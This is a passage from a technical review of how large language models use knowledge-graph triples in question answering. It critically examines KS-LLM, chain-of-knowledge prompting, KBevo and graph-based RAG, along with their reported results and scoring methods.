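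The first column is the strongest evidence for the method. Zheng and colleagues don't give the number of TriviaQA questions, but 19 of their 21 scores on that set correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 725, so that is almost certainly the sample size. Of these, Vicuna answered 373 correctly from memory. Triples alone added 6 correct answers and the selected sentences alone added 1, but together they added 51. Chance can move a score on 725 questions by about two percentage points either way, so the small gains are within the range of chance and the large one is probably real. The large gain fits the Babe Ruth example, in which the triples list the candidates and a sentence identifies one of them.

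On Natural Questions, the combination also gained more than the two parts separately for all three models. However, giving the model the whole generated document did nearly as well, and KS-LLM beat the best full-document result by only about half a point for each model.

On WebQuestions, adding evidence sentences to the triples raised Vicuna's score only from 21.79 to 21.85. The scores are consistent with percentages of the set's 2,032 test questions, so the difference is one question. Triples alone produced almost all of the gain over the baseline of 17.91.

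The paper's abstract presents KS-LLM as the best method on all three sets, but on TriviaQA Llama 2 did better with no evidence. The 13B version scored 62.07 with no evidence and 55.72 with KS-LLM, and the 7B version fell from 51.03 to 44.14. KS-LLM's best result on the set was 58.48, with Vicuna, which is still lower than the no-evidence score of Llama 2 13B, a model of the same size. Every question has documents that a person could use to answer it, so even the best score leaves more than a third of the answerable questions wrong. For comparison, BiDAF, a reading program that Joshi and colleagues trained on their TriviaQA data in 2017, scored about 50 on the verified web questions.

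The least favorable result for the method is in the third row of the table, where the program skips the triples and picks the two sentences closest to the question itself. These sentences led to higher scores than those chosen with triples in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, all except Vicuna on Natural Questions. This may be because guessed triples about the subject leave out what the question asks. For example, the question about Babe Ruth contains "last" and "home run", but none of the five triples contains either. Similarly, Sengupta and Wang later found that searching with guessed triples doesn't seem to find better passages than searching with the question.

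KS-LLM may benefit more from putting triples next to text in the final prompt than from using triples to choose the text. The experiment does not include the condition that would test this, which pairs guessed triples with the two sentences closest to the question. That condition would be easy to run and might well beat KS-LLM.

### Why Llama 2 got worse

Zheng and colleagues attribute Llama 2's trouble on TriviaQA to the documents, many of which are web pages with fragments that aren't ordinary sentences, such as a headline followed by a section name, the site's address and a date. They think Llama 2 is not adapted to knowledge in that form.

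The paper's own table makes this hard to accept as the main cause. Triples alone contain no web text, yet they lowered Llama 2 13B's score by more than 8 points and Llama 2 7B's by more than 10, the largest drops for either model. When given the two sentences closest to the question, which came from the same web pages, the 13B model scored 62.76, slightly above its score from memory. Vicuna, which is fine-tuned from Llama 2, also lost no points when given these pages.

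It seems more likely that the triples themselves lowered the score. A model that already answers 62% of trivia questions correctly can easily lose correct answers if it first writes a list of half-relevant facts, some of them false, and then treats the list as evidence. Vicuna started from a lower score, so it had more room to improve. Formatting may also have contributed. Zheng and colleagues used slightly different instructions for different models to get single-name replies, and EM gives no credit for a correct answer inside a longer sentence. They report no sample of Llama 2's errors, so we can't tell how much of the drop each explanation accounts for.

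### Longer documents, worse answers

Another test measured how the length of the document affected Vicuna on TriviaQA. The model read the first 300, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 tokens of each document:

| What the model reads | EM | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 51.45 | 3 min 40 s |
| 300 tokens of the document | 52.69 | 4 min 41 s |
| 500 tokens | 49.52 | 5 min 22 s |
| 1,000 tokens | 47.45 | 7 min 10 s |
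| 2,000 tokens | 37.66 | 11 min 31 s |
| KS-LLM (triples and two sentences) | 58.48 | not reported |

The 2,000-token version contains all of the 300-token version, so it must include the answer at least as often, yet Vicuna scored 15 points lower with it. That score was also almost 14 points lower than with no document, so Vicuna got many questions wrong that it would have answered correctly from memory. The extra text added other names and dates, and a model of this kind easily picks the wrong one, as it did when it placed Babe Ruth in Philadelphia.

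The same test weakens the main comparison. Joshi and colleagues report that TriviaQA's documents average 2,895 words, so the 300 tokens used by the ordinary document baseline cover less than a tenth of a typical one. The person who verified the questions had the full document, so the answer may come after those 300 tokens. When Joshi and colleagues cut documents off at 800 words for BiDAF, the answer lay beyond the cut in 15 of the 100 errors they examined. KS-LLM appears to choose its sentences from the whole document, so some of its advantage over the baseline could come from text that the baseline left out. Any method that searches the full document would have the same advantage, including the one that searches with the question.

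Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of sentences that the program keeps. Keeping two worked best on both TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The score fell gradually as the number grew, but KS-LLM stayed ahead of the baselines throughout. They seem to have chosen the number using the same questions they report scores for, which slightly inflates the method's scores. KS-LLM's final prompt is short, but the model first has to write triples in a separate step. Without a running time for the full method, it's not clear how much time it saves.

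The length test used a small model from 2023. Models of late 2026 handle much longer inputs, so there is less reason now to cut a document down to two sentences, except perhaps where cost forces someone to use a small model.

### When the triples contain the answer

The triples that the model writes before answering may already contain or imply the answer. Vicuna's list for Babe Ruth includes (Babe Ruth, played for, Boston Braves), and the triples about Jamie Lee Curtis include her birthday, which determines her star sign. KS-LLM can then answer correctly from the model's own knowledge, even if the evidence sentences it selects are useless.

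This is legitimate, since related facts can help a model recall what it has stored. The WebQuestions result looks like such recall, because Vicuna's triples alone led to 79 more correct answers than the bare question, and adding the sentences led to just one more correct answer. But this kind of gain should disappear when the model doesn't know the fact, for instance because the fact is obscure or newer than its training data, and people most want outside evidence for those questions.

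Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, examined the same worry about a related technique, in which a model writes an imaginary document about a claim and a retriever uses it to look for real evidence. They tested seven language models on three sets of claims that people had already checked against sources. Another model then judged whether each imaginary document contained a sentence that followed from the known evidence, which would suggest that the first model had remembered that evidence. It found such a sentence for more than 40% of the claims in most settings, and for 84% in the highest case.

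They then scored the two groups of claims separately. On FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, a plain keyword search found 31% of the known evidence in its top five results. With documents written by GPT-4o mini, this rose to 36.4%. The share found was 40.5% for claims where the model had reproduced some of the evidence and only 23.8% for the rest. This pattern held, with a few exceptions, across all models and sets of claims.

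The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 31% figure covers all claims. Claims about well-known matters are probably easier both for the model to remember and for a keyword search to handle, so the plain search may also have done worse than 31% on the second group. The test shows that the technique works best where the model already knows the evidence, but it is less certain whether the technique does harm elsewhere.

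Nobody seems to have run this simple test on KS-LLM. It would mean either scoring the questions whose triples contain the right answer separately from the others, or deleting the triples that contain the answer and running the last step again. If the gain remained when the triples didn't contain the answer, the triples would be helping in some way other than supplying it.

### Later work

KS-LLM does not seem to have been replicated, with either the original models or newer ones. Later work has instead changed the design. In *Following Occam's Razor*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues list two problems with mixing triples and text: the triples often repeat the text, and extracting them loses information.

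Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*, also reduce documents to a few sentences, but their system searches for what is missing and not for what the model guesses. It works in rounds:

1. A small model, the judge, reads the question and the sentences collected so far and decides whether they are enough to answer.
2. If they aren't, the judge writes a note with a "target" (an entity) and a "slot" (the attribute or relation that is missing).
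3. The program adds the target and slot to the original question and retrieves six documents.
4. Another model picks useful sentences by number, so it cannot reword or invent them.
5. After at most four searches, a model answers from the question and the collected sentences.

For example, one question asks which country the director of *Home Alone* was born in. After the system finds a sentence naming Chris Columbus as the director, the note would have "Chris Columbus" as its target and "country of birth" as its slot. The note is effectively an open triple, (Chris Columbus, country of birth, ?).

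The judge may use only the collected sentences to decide whether there is enough evidence. Li and colleagues trained it on real intermediate states of the system, using labels that GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, produced under the same rule. This removes the circularity in KS-LLM, where the model's own guesses count as part of the evidence. The final prompt contains no triples, so S2G-RAG does not test whether triples help a model once it has the right sentences.

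Using Llama 3 8B to write the answers and a keyword search to find documents, S2G-RAG scored an EM of 72.0 on TriviaQA, compared with 55.7 for the same model with no documents. These figures aren't comparable with KS-LLM's, because S2G-RAG had to find the documents itself and the questions came from the full development set. SIM-RAG, an earlier system that also decides after each round whether to keep searching, scored 70.7. Li and colleagues' gain over SIM-RAG was much larger on HotpotQA, where S2G-RAG scored 43.3 and SIM-RAG 32.7.

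## Reasoning written as triples and checked: chain-of-knowledge prompting

KS-LLM has the model write triples mainly so that a program can search with them. A model can also write triples as the steps of its reasoning, in a form that a program can check one fact at a time. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Language Models Reasoning with Chain-of-Knowledge Prompting*, proposed a method of this kind. (They are a different team from Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, who measured the cost of checking presuppositions.)

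Chain-of-knowledge prompting builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples show the model how to write out its steps in prose before it answers. That prose often contains invented facts. In one example, the model had to judge whether "Derrick White backhanded a shot" is a plausible sentence. It reasoned that White was most likely a hockey player, though he plays basketball, and got the question wrong. It is hard for a program to find that error in a paragraph, but a program can look up the triple (Derrick White, isA, hockey player) in a database.

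### The prompt

In chain-of-knowledge prompting, each worked example has a list of evidence triples, a short explanation in prose, and the answer. In outline, the prompt for questions about sports looks like this:

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Is it plausible that Jayson Tatum was caught offside in a Champions League semifinal? |
| Evidence triples | (Jayson Tatum, isA, basketball player), (being caught offside, is part of, soccer) |
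| Explanation | Offside is a rule in soccer, but Tatum plays basketball. |
| Answer | No |
| Five more worked examples | The same layout |
| The new question | The model continues from here |

The model copies the layout. For the Golden Lion question it might write (2018 Golden Lion, awarded to, Roma) and (Roma, filmed in, Mexico City), then a sentence that joins the two, and finally the answer, "Mexico City". The model guesses these triples, whereas Su and colleagues' chains leave blanks for a search to fill.

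Wang and colleagues took four to eight questions per task and had a model write reasoning steps in prose for each. A program then retrieved related triples from a knowledge base that combined facts from Wikidata with sources on word meanings, common sense, everyday events and causes. Five experts wrote the evidence triples from this material. The team made five versions of each prompt and kept the one that scored best on a sample of training questions.

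### The reliability score

After the model answers, a program scores the response. With n evidence triples T, an explanation H, a question Q and an answer A, the score is

C = γ · (1/n) · Σ f(triple) + (1 − γ) · sim(H, [Q; T; A])

where γ is 0.5 by default. The first term is for factuality. If a triple is in the knowledge base, f is 1. If it isn't, f comes from TransR, a model that estimates whether a missing triple is plausible. The second term is for what Wang and colleagues call faithfulness. A sentence-embedding program measures how similar the explanation is to the question, triples and answer strung together.

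TransR comes from Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Learning Entity and Relation Embeddings for Knowledge Graph Completion*. It represents the subject, relation and object as vectors s, r and o. A matrix M for each relation converts the entities into a space specific to that relation, and the score is a squared distance:

d = ‖sM + r − oM‖²

Training lowers d for triples in the graph and raises it for corrupted copies in which another entity replaces the subject or object, so a low d indicates a plausible triple. Lin and colleagues limit each of the three vectors to a length of at most 1, which keeps d between 0 and 9. Chain-of-knowledge uses a variant with a small extra term, in which a low value still indicates a plausible triple.

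This creates a problem, because the reliability score treats high values as good. Suppose the model answers "Rome" to the Golden Lion question. Its first triple, (2018 Golden Lion, awarded to, Roma), is in the knowledge base and scores 1. Its second, (Roma, filmed in, Rome), isn't there, and TransR gives it a distance of 4. If the similarity term is 0.8, then

C = 0.5 × (1 + 4)/2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.25 + 0.40 = 1.65

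Now suppose the model had written (Roma, filmed in, Mexico City), that this triple was also missing from the knowledge base, and that TransR gave it a distance of 0.25. The table compares the two cases, using distances and a similarity invented for illustration. The last column replaces the distance d with 1/(1 + d), which is close to 1 when d is small.

| Second triple | d | C with d unchanged | C with 1/(1 + d) |
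|---|---|---|---|
| (Roma, filmed in, Rome) | 4 | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| (Roma, filmed in, Mexico City) | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

With a pass mark of 0.75, the unchanged TransR distance would accept Rome and reject Mexico City, so it can't enter the sum as it stands. Wang and colleagues state that C lies between 0 and 1, which a raw distance would violate, so their code presumably converts it, but they don't describe how. *A survey of embedding models of entities and relationships* (2017) puts a minus sign in front of TransR's distance so that higher means more plausible, but the resulting values are zero or below, which is still outside the range for C. Distances may not be comparable between relations either. When Lin and colleagues used TransR to classify triples as true or false, they tuned a separate cut-off for each relation.

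Even a corrected score can stay high when a triple is false, because it averages over triples. With a similarity of 0.8, a chain of five triples scores 0.90 if all are true and 0.80 if one is false (f = 0), although one false hop is enough to make the answer wrong. The similarity term can't help much, since an explanation that repeats the false triple will match it closely.

Later systems changed this step. *KGARevion* (2024), a system for biomedical questions, deletes a triple if both entities are in the graph and a trained model judges the triple false, but keeps it if either entity is missing, since the graph may be incomplete. *ReGraM* (2026), also for medicine, accepts a triple if a trained classifier scores it 0.5 or above, and otherwise has the language model revise it up to twice.

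### Correcting the triples and asking again

A response that scores too low goes through what Wang and colleagues call rethinking:

1. The program picks out the triples whose own factuality score is below the threshold.
2. It fetches the corresponding correct triples from the knowledge base and adds them to the prompt.
3. The model writes new triples, a new explanation and a new answer, which the program scores again.
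4. If no response passes after a set number of rounds, the program keeps the answer with the highest score.

Most of the gain came in the first three rounds. Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy could drop by about two points at thresholds below 0.25. They attribute this to irrelevant triples, reasoning that a low threshold sends almost every question back for correction. Under the procedure above, a low threshold should instead let almost every response through. Their explanation would make sense if lower scores were better, as with a TransR distance, so either the paper or the code may contain an inconsistency.

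The correction can come close to supplying the answer. For a task that asks for the last letters of several names, the team built a dictionary with entries such as (system, last letter, m). When the model misread the last letter of "Vishal" as "i", the program inserted the triple with "l", and the model corrected its answer. For a question about who plays Mary Jane in *Spider-Man 3*, the inserted triple named Kirsten Dunst as one of the film's stars. The model's first attempt is still useful because it shows the program which fact to look up. When the team added triples before any reasoning, they got irrelevant ones, such as Dunst's occupation.

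A corrected answer may also come with an explanation that doesn't support it. One multiple-choice question asks in which island country ferrets are popular. The model first placed North Carolina in Britain. After the correction it correctly chose Great Britain, but it still explained that only North Carolina fitted. The faithfulness term should catch this kind of mismatch.

### Results with GPT-3.5

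Wang and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and GPT-3.5-turbo, both long out of date. The table gives accuracy for GPT-3.5-turbo. The second column shows accuracy when the most common answer from ten ordinary chains of thought is used.

| Question set | Chain of thought | Ten chains, majority | Chain of knowledge | With checking and rethinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 76.5 | 78.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
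| StrategyQA | 62.6 | 63.7 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 82.6 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
| ARC-c | 84.9 | 86.5 | 85.7 | 86.6 |
| Sports | 84.0 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| BoolQ | 65.1 | 66.6 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| Last letters | 73.0 | 74.5 | 63.1 | 65.4 |

The first six sets cover common sense and general facts, and all have multiple-choice or yes/no answers. On these, writing triples added 0.6 to 2.8 points over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The smallest gain, about 7 of 1,221 questions, could easily be chance, but triples helped on all six sets, as they did with text-davinci-002. Some of the gain may come from choosing the best of five prompts, if the baseline prompt wasn't chosen the same way. Checking and rethinking added another 0.7 to 1.5 points. On four of the six sets, though, a majority vote over ten ordinary chains of thought, which needs no triples or knowledge base, did about as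 well as the whole method.

Reasoning of either kind didn't always improve scores. With text-davinci-002, prompting with examples that gave only questions and answers scored 79.5 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 75.4 for chain of knowledge and 77.3 for chain of knowledge with checking.

On the last-letter task, triples lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 73.0 to 63.1. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this drop and describe the method as an improvement on such tasks. The worked examples misspell the relation as "last latter", but text-davinci-002 scored about the same with triples as without them (59.4 and 59.0), so the typo is unlikely to be the cause.

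The larger gains came in arithmetic, where there was no knowledge base to check the triples against. GPT-3.5-turbo's score rose from 79.1 to 83.2 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 55.1 to 60.2 on AQuA, a smaller maths set. The triples in these prompts, such as (21 − 15, equal, 6), are closer to equations than to facts about the world. This suggests that the layout accounts for some of the gain, regardless of what the triples contain.

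The team also removed parts of the prompt one at a time on four tasks. On all four, including last letters, accuracy fell more without the triples than without the prose explanations. This test presumably used text-davinci-002, because the prompt without triples is ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, which beat chain of knowledge on last letters with GPT-3.5-turbo.

### Random triples in the examples

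Wang and colleagues then replaced a growing share of the triples in the worked examples with random ones from the knowledge base. Accuracy on five tasks fell only slightly, even when every example triple was random.

The paper's own prompts already contained false triples by accident, including (blue whale, hasA, gills) and (1, exceeds, 5). In another example, the question is whether the baseball pitcher Gerrit Cole could plausibly commit a handball. The evidence lists Cole as a soccer player and handballs as part of soccer, which supports "yes", but the example's answer is "no".

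Most likely, the examples teach the model a procedure of listing relevant facts before choosing an answer. The facts about the new question come from the model's weights, so false facts in the examples matter little. The subject of the examples matters somewhat, though. When the team used maths examples with text-davinci-002, the score on CommonsenseQA fell from 75.4 to 73.6, about the level of ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, and the score on StrategyQA fell from 66.6 to 61.4, which is below that level.

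The test is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the triples were random. Each example kept its question, its explanation and a last line with the right answer, from which the model could have learned the task. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds a similar flaw in studies that corrupt a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changes. If the reasoning ends with an intact answer line, small models tend to follow that line whatever the steps contain, though the effect shrinks towards zero in a model with 32 billion parameters.

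Training experiments gave results similar to those with random triples, up to a limit. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that a model trained on worked solutions with 70% of their digits corrupted averaged 62% across several benchmarks, 4.3 points below the same model trained on correct solutions. When every digit was corrupted, the average fell to 2.7%. Disrupting the structure of the solutions hurt performance far more than putting errors in their content.

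The random triples were in the examples, and the model still wrote its own triples for each test question, so this does not mean that a model can safely reason from false triples about the question it is answering. A direct test would be to alter the model's own triples and check whether its answer changes.

### Newer models and cited triples

Stronger models seem to gain less from writing triples first. The average gain from chain of knowledge was smaller with GPT-4 (1.0 point) than with text-davinci-002 (1.6). *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions with Wikidata triples in the prompt. Making the models list their evidence triples before the answer instead of after it raised the accuracy of their citations by 0.028 and lowered F1 by 0.021, on scales from 0 to 1. With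 so few questions, both changes could be noise. An instruction to think step by step lowered F1 by 0.020 to 0.043 on questions of two to four hops. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), step-by-step prompting helped small open models on some knowledge tests and hurt them on others.

The two results don't conflict, because Canedo's models chose from triples they had been given, while chain-of-knowledge prompting makes a model recall triples itself. *KiRAG* (2025) also has the model choose from triples it is given. A program extracts the candidates from retrieved documents, and the model uses them to extend its chain of reasoning one step at a time.

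### Letting a database finish the triple

Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, go further and stop the model from writing the object of a triple. In their system, KBevo, the model first reads a collection of documents and extracts triples into a database. Then, when it answers a question, it writes an entity and a relation, and a program inserts the value from the database. For the Golden Lion question, the model would write "2018 Golden Lion" and "awarded to", and the program would insert "Roma" before the model went on to the filming location.

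The program compares the embedding of the entity and relation with those in the database and returns up to four close matches, or "unknown" if nothing is close enough. It also stores every triple in reverse so the model can start from either end, which Su and colleagues' method couldn't do. Each lookup adds about ten tokens to the text, far fewer than a passage would.

The same model does both jobs, and training rewards both according to the final answers. For each training question, the model builds four databases and writes eight answers from each. An answer's reward is its F1. A database's reward is the average over its eight answers:

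R = (1/8) · (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1₈)

If one database averages 0.6 and the other three average 0.4, training makes the model more likely to extract triples the way it did for the higher-scoring one. The model learns to store facts in a form that it can later find.

Noonan and colleagues used two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The table gives EM for the larger one. Search-R1 is a similar system that learns from the same kind of reward but searches ordinary passages. PopQA is a set of one-hop questions.

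| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside evidence | 12.3 | 1.5 | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RAG | 32.4 | 6.7 | 20.3 | 63.1 |
| Search-R1 (passages) | 51.1 | 22.6 | 50.4 | 71.8 |
| KBevo before reward training | 35.6 | 16.7 | 40.7 | 54.3 |
| KBevo | 46.1 | 26.4 | 51.4 | 62.5 |

KBevo beat Search-R1 on MuSiQue and narrowly on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but lost on the other two datasets and on average (46.6 to 49.0). The comparison probably favours KBevo, which first trained on 6,000 worked solutions from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, while Search-R1 had a single example in its prompt. Without those solutions, KBevo stopped using the database during reward training and answered from memory. A fairly short period of training on them was enough to prevent this, which fits the idea that examples mainly teach a format.

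Jointly training the model to build and query the database made up for its small size. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, KBevo averaged 35.6 on samples from the three multi-hop sets. When Noonan and colleagues swapped in a database that an existing extraction method had built with Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell to 24.6, partly because KBevo hadn't learned to query that database. With a database extracted by Gemini, the average was 37.2, so anyone with access to a strong extraction model may not need the joint training.

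Compared with chain of knowledge, KBevo moves the risk of error from the model's memory to the database, where an editor can change a fact without retraining the model. The model can still go wrong by querying the wrong relation, accepting a poor match, or answering from memory anyway. A judge model rated 55% of the answers as fully supported by the retrieved triples, up from 48% before reward training.

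The reward also increased the share of triples with no support in the documents, from 1.5% to 6.2% in the 4-billion-parameter model. The reward depends only on the final answers, and the model looked up only about 5% of the triples it had stored, so it did not directly penalise false ones. The share of answers that drew on at least one unsupported triple rose from 9% to 42%, partly because the model stored many more triples. When Noonan and colleagues deleted the triples the judge had marked as unsupported, EM on HotpotQA rose from 41.2 to 43.6.

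## What a triple states that prose leaves implicit, and what it drops

KS-LLM, chain-of-knowledge prompting and KBevo all depend on the idea that triples supply relations that prose lacks. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Prose leaves some relations implicit, or scatters them across documents.
2. A triple states those relations outright.
3. A language model reads a relation more reliably in that form.
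4. Turning prose into triples loses nothing that the answer needs.

If all four hold, a model should answer better from the triples in a document than from the document itself. Guessed and looked-up triples can also help by adding facts that the documents lack, but a sentence stating the same fact would help just as much.

### Relations that prose leaves implicit or scattered

Prose most clearly leaves names implicit when it uses pronouns or similar stand-ins, such as "the film" for *Roma* in the sample passage or "the team" in the sentence about Babe Ruth's home runs. Retrieval often makes this worse by separating a sentence from the one that contains the name.

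A sentence can also imply a relation without naming it. Noonan and colleagues include an example in their extraction prompt, "Albert Einstein was a German theoretical physicist", from which the model should extract (Albert Einstein, nationality, Germany) and (Albert Einstein, occupation, theoretical physicist). Neither "nationality" nor "occupation" occurs in the sentence. They instruct the model to write out such relations and not to use pronouns as entities.

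Sometimes the relevant facts are in different places. One question for KBevo asks where the co-writer of the song "In My Blood" was born and raised. The system looked up (In My Blood, co-written by, Jessica Origliasso) and then (Jessica Origliasso, born in, Albany Creek, Queensland). This works only if both triples use the same name for the same person, and documents often have several names for one thing. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, give the example of a graph with separate entries for "LLMs", "LLM", "llms", "Large Language Models" and "modelos de lenguaje grandes". (They are a different team from the designers of KS-LLM.)

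Prose does leave relations implicit, and a triple states them only if the extractor makes the inference. *OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph that GPT-4 extracted from statements about COVID-19. One statement reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved chloroquine for emergency use against the disease. The graph contained (chloroquine, inhibits, 2019-ncov), from another statement, but lacked (chloroquine, treats, sars-cov-2). It also had the virus under two names, since 2019-nCoV was the provisional name for SARS-CoV-2.

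Ieng and colleagues count the "treats" triple as a fact that the extraction missed, but approval for emergency use doesn't show that a drug works. The FDA withdrew this approval in June 2020, and large trials found no benefit. The triple would have been a stronger claim than the one in the text, so GPT-4 was arguably right to leave it out.

### Why the links between facts matter

Zheng, Yang and colleagues studied graph-based RAG, in which a system extracts triples from a collection, joins them into a graph and searches the graph for evidence. They argue that such a system has no advantage over ordinary RAG unless it performs entity resolution, which means working out which names refer to the same thing and merging them. The argument runs as follows:

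1. The system cuts the documents into chunks and extracts triples from each chunk separately, so every triple comes from a single chunk.
2. Without merging, the *Roma* in a chunk about the Venice festival and the *Roma* in a chunk about filming locations remain two separate points in the graph.
3. No path then leads from one chunk's triples to another's, and the graph is just a collection of small, unconnected graphs.
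4. A search can only pick out some of these small graphs, and each contains nothing that wasn't already in its chunk.
5. An ordinary retriever that picked the same chunks would give the model the same information, so the answers should be the same too.

They call this an intuitive argument, not a formal proof, and the last step is its weak point. The triples contain less than the chunk, so the unconnected graph could do worse than ordinary RAG. The step also assumes that a model reads triples and text equally well. If triples were easier to read, the graph could help even without links between chunks. The argument does establish that extracting triples adds no information within a chunk, so any gain in information has to come from connecting chunks.

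A system can also make those connections when the question arrives. T²RAG repeatedly fills in a name and then searches for it, which achieves much the same result, though less well on the longest chains.

Most systems at least merge names with identical spelling, but it is unclear how much merging variant names helps. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four graph-based systems and four document collections, covering agriculture, computer science, law and a mixture of subjects. They grouped entities with similar embeddings and merged them until the number of entities had fallen by 40%, then deleted implausible triples. A language model compared answers from the original and cleaned graphs on 125 questions per collection.

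In 15 of the 16 combinations of system and collection, the judge preferred the answers from the cleaned graph overall, and the other was a tie. The margins were small, with win rates of 50.4% to 58.4%. On 125 questions, chance alone can move a win rate by almost nine points either way, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single result. The judge rated how comprehensive, varied and helpful the answers were without an answer key, so the experiment doesn't show that merging made them more accurate.

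The merging may have lost useful distinctions. In one example from the computer science graph, the program merged "Naive Bayes Model" and "Support Vector Machine Model" into "Decision Tree". These are three different methods, so a question about which one a study used could now get the wrong answer. On two of the collections, the program could remove up to 70% of the entities before the judge began to prefer the original graph. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the graphs, but it could also mean that the judge didn't notice the lost distinctions.

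Deleting weak triples helped less than merging entities. For this step, a language model scored each triple from 0 to 1, and the program deleted those below 0.2. The model saw only the triple and not the text it came from, and the prompt asked whether the triple was common sense. This led to some odd decisions:

- It gave 0.1 to a triple that named Michael Scott as a defendant in a securities lawsuit, on the grounds that Michael Scott is a character in the television series *The Office*. The defendant was presumably a real person of the same name.
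- It gave 0.1 to a triple that listed "Turtle" as a borrower in a financial agreement, because turtles don't borrow money. Turtle was almost certainly a company.

A filter like this removes triples the model rates as unlikely. But people add outside evidence mainly to supply information the model lacks, so the filter will tend to delete the most useful triples. Giving the model the source passage would be an obvious improvement.

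### How the wording of a triple affects the model

There is little evidence that models read triples better than prose. Canedo compared seven ways of writing the same facts and found that prose did about as well as the best triple formats. The two worst formats were the only ones that replaced relation names with Wikidata codes, such as P915 for "filming location".

Ieng and colleagues compared triples with sentences on a different task, in which the model Mistral 7B judged whether a candidate triple was true. They used 500 candidates from each of four graphs, half of them true. The table gives F1 for the best-performing version of the prompt, which also included a few related triples. (F1 here measures how well the model picked out the true candidates, not overlap between words.)

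| Graph | Candidate as a sentence | Candidate as a triple |
|---|---|---|
| CoDEx-M (from Wikidata) | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Socio-economic (extracted by a language model) | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| FB15k-237 (general facts) | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| WN18RR (relations between word meanings) | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Sentences did better on two graphs, triples did better on one, and they tied on the fourth. WN18RR has entity names such as "pistacia.n.01", which are awkward to put into a sentence. One false candidate was (theophrastaceae.n.01, member meronym, pistacia.n.01), which places the pistachio genus in the wrong plant family. Mistral rejected it as a triple but accepted it as the sentence "A member of the Theophrastaceae is a pistachio tree". The natural wording may have made the false claim more convincing.

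An earlier thesis, *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025), reports that triples work best for simple one-hop questions. It also describes a common-sense question that GPT-3.5 answered correctly when given the relevant knowledge as sentences but struggled with when given the same knowledge as triples.

A model can first convert triples into sentences, which may sometimes work better, but the conversion can change the facts. With a simple prompt, Ieng and colleagues asked Mistral 7B to turn each of 500 candidate triples from CoDEx-M into a sentence, and it altered the meaning of 38 (about 8%). Typically, it rewrote a false triple so that the sentence looked true. For example, a model might turn (Roma, filmed in, Rome) into "*Roma* was filmed in Mexico City", which would hide the error from any later check. When the prompt told the model to convert each triple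 as it stood, whether or not it was valid, and to avoid negative wording, it converted all 500 correctly. The sample contained many false candidates by design, so the error rate would probably be lower for a graph of mostly true facts.

Larger models make subtler changes. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, had several models write text from graphs of one to seven triples, using a detailed prompt and three worked examples. They checked 110 outputs by hand for each of two models. Nemotron-3-Ultra, an open model with 550 billion parameters, never contradicted the graph and left out a triple only once, but it added unsupported detail in 9 outputs. T5-large, a much smaller model they trained for the task, had 14 faulty outputs, most with a wrong relation or an altered name, and it left out at least one triple in 11.

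The added detail can be a slightly stronger relation. In the full test set, for example, "plays for" replaced "club", "official language" replaced "language" and "county seat" replaced "largest city". The largest city in a county is often not its seat, so a question about the seat could get a confident wrong answer from a graph that never contained the seat. Two judge models used as automatic checks caught only one of the twelve cases of unsupported detail in the hand-checked sample, although they found most of the contradictions and nearly all of the omissions.

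Priyanka and colleagues also found that errors increased with the number of triples. One judge model marked 8% of T5-large's outputs as unfaithful for graphs of one or two triples, and 26% for graphs of four or more. The share rose much more slowly for the models that worked from a prompt alone.

### What a triple drops

A triple holds two entities and one relation. If a sentence contains anything else, the extractor has to put it in another triple or lose it. The table shows what can be lost. Its first three cases are shortened from *PropRAG* (Wang, 2025), which uses them to argue against triples.

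| Sentence | Triple | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The drug shrank tumours in a phase 2 trial, but only in patients under 50 with a KRAS mutation. | (drug, reduced, tumour size) | The conditions |
| Records indicate that Lincoln signed the preliminary Emancipation Proclamation in September 1862. | (Lincoln, signed, Emancipation Proclamation) | The source, the date and the word "preliminary" |
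| Acme sold Beta to Global Holdings for $500 million on May 10. | (Acme, sold, Beta) | The buyer, the price and the date |
| Cuarón did not film *Roma* in Rome. | (Roma, filmed in, Rome) | "Not" |
| Kidney disease may be associated with changes in the cerebellum. | (kidney disease, has finding site, cerebellum) | "May" |

A missing date may not matter until a question depends on it, as with the list of Babe Ruth's teams. A missing condition is more dangerous. Someone who asks whether the drug works would get "yes" based on the triple, even though the trial supports that answer only for a small group of patients.

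A triple that drops a "not" from the text reverses the fact. *KGCQual* (2026), a proposal for measuring the quality of extracted graphs, cites earlier work in which the best systems for open-ended extraction mishandled negation in up to 40% of cases. Language models probably handle negation better than those older systems.

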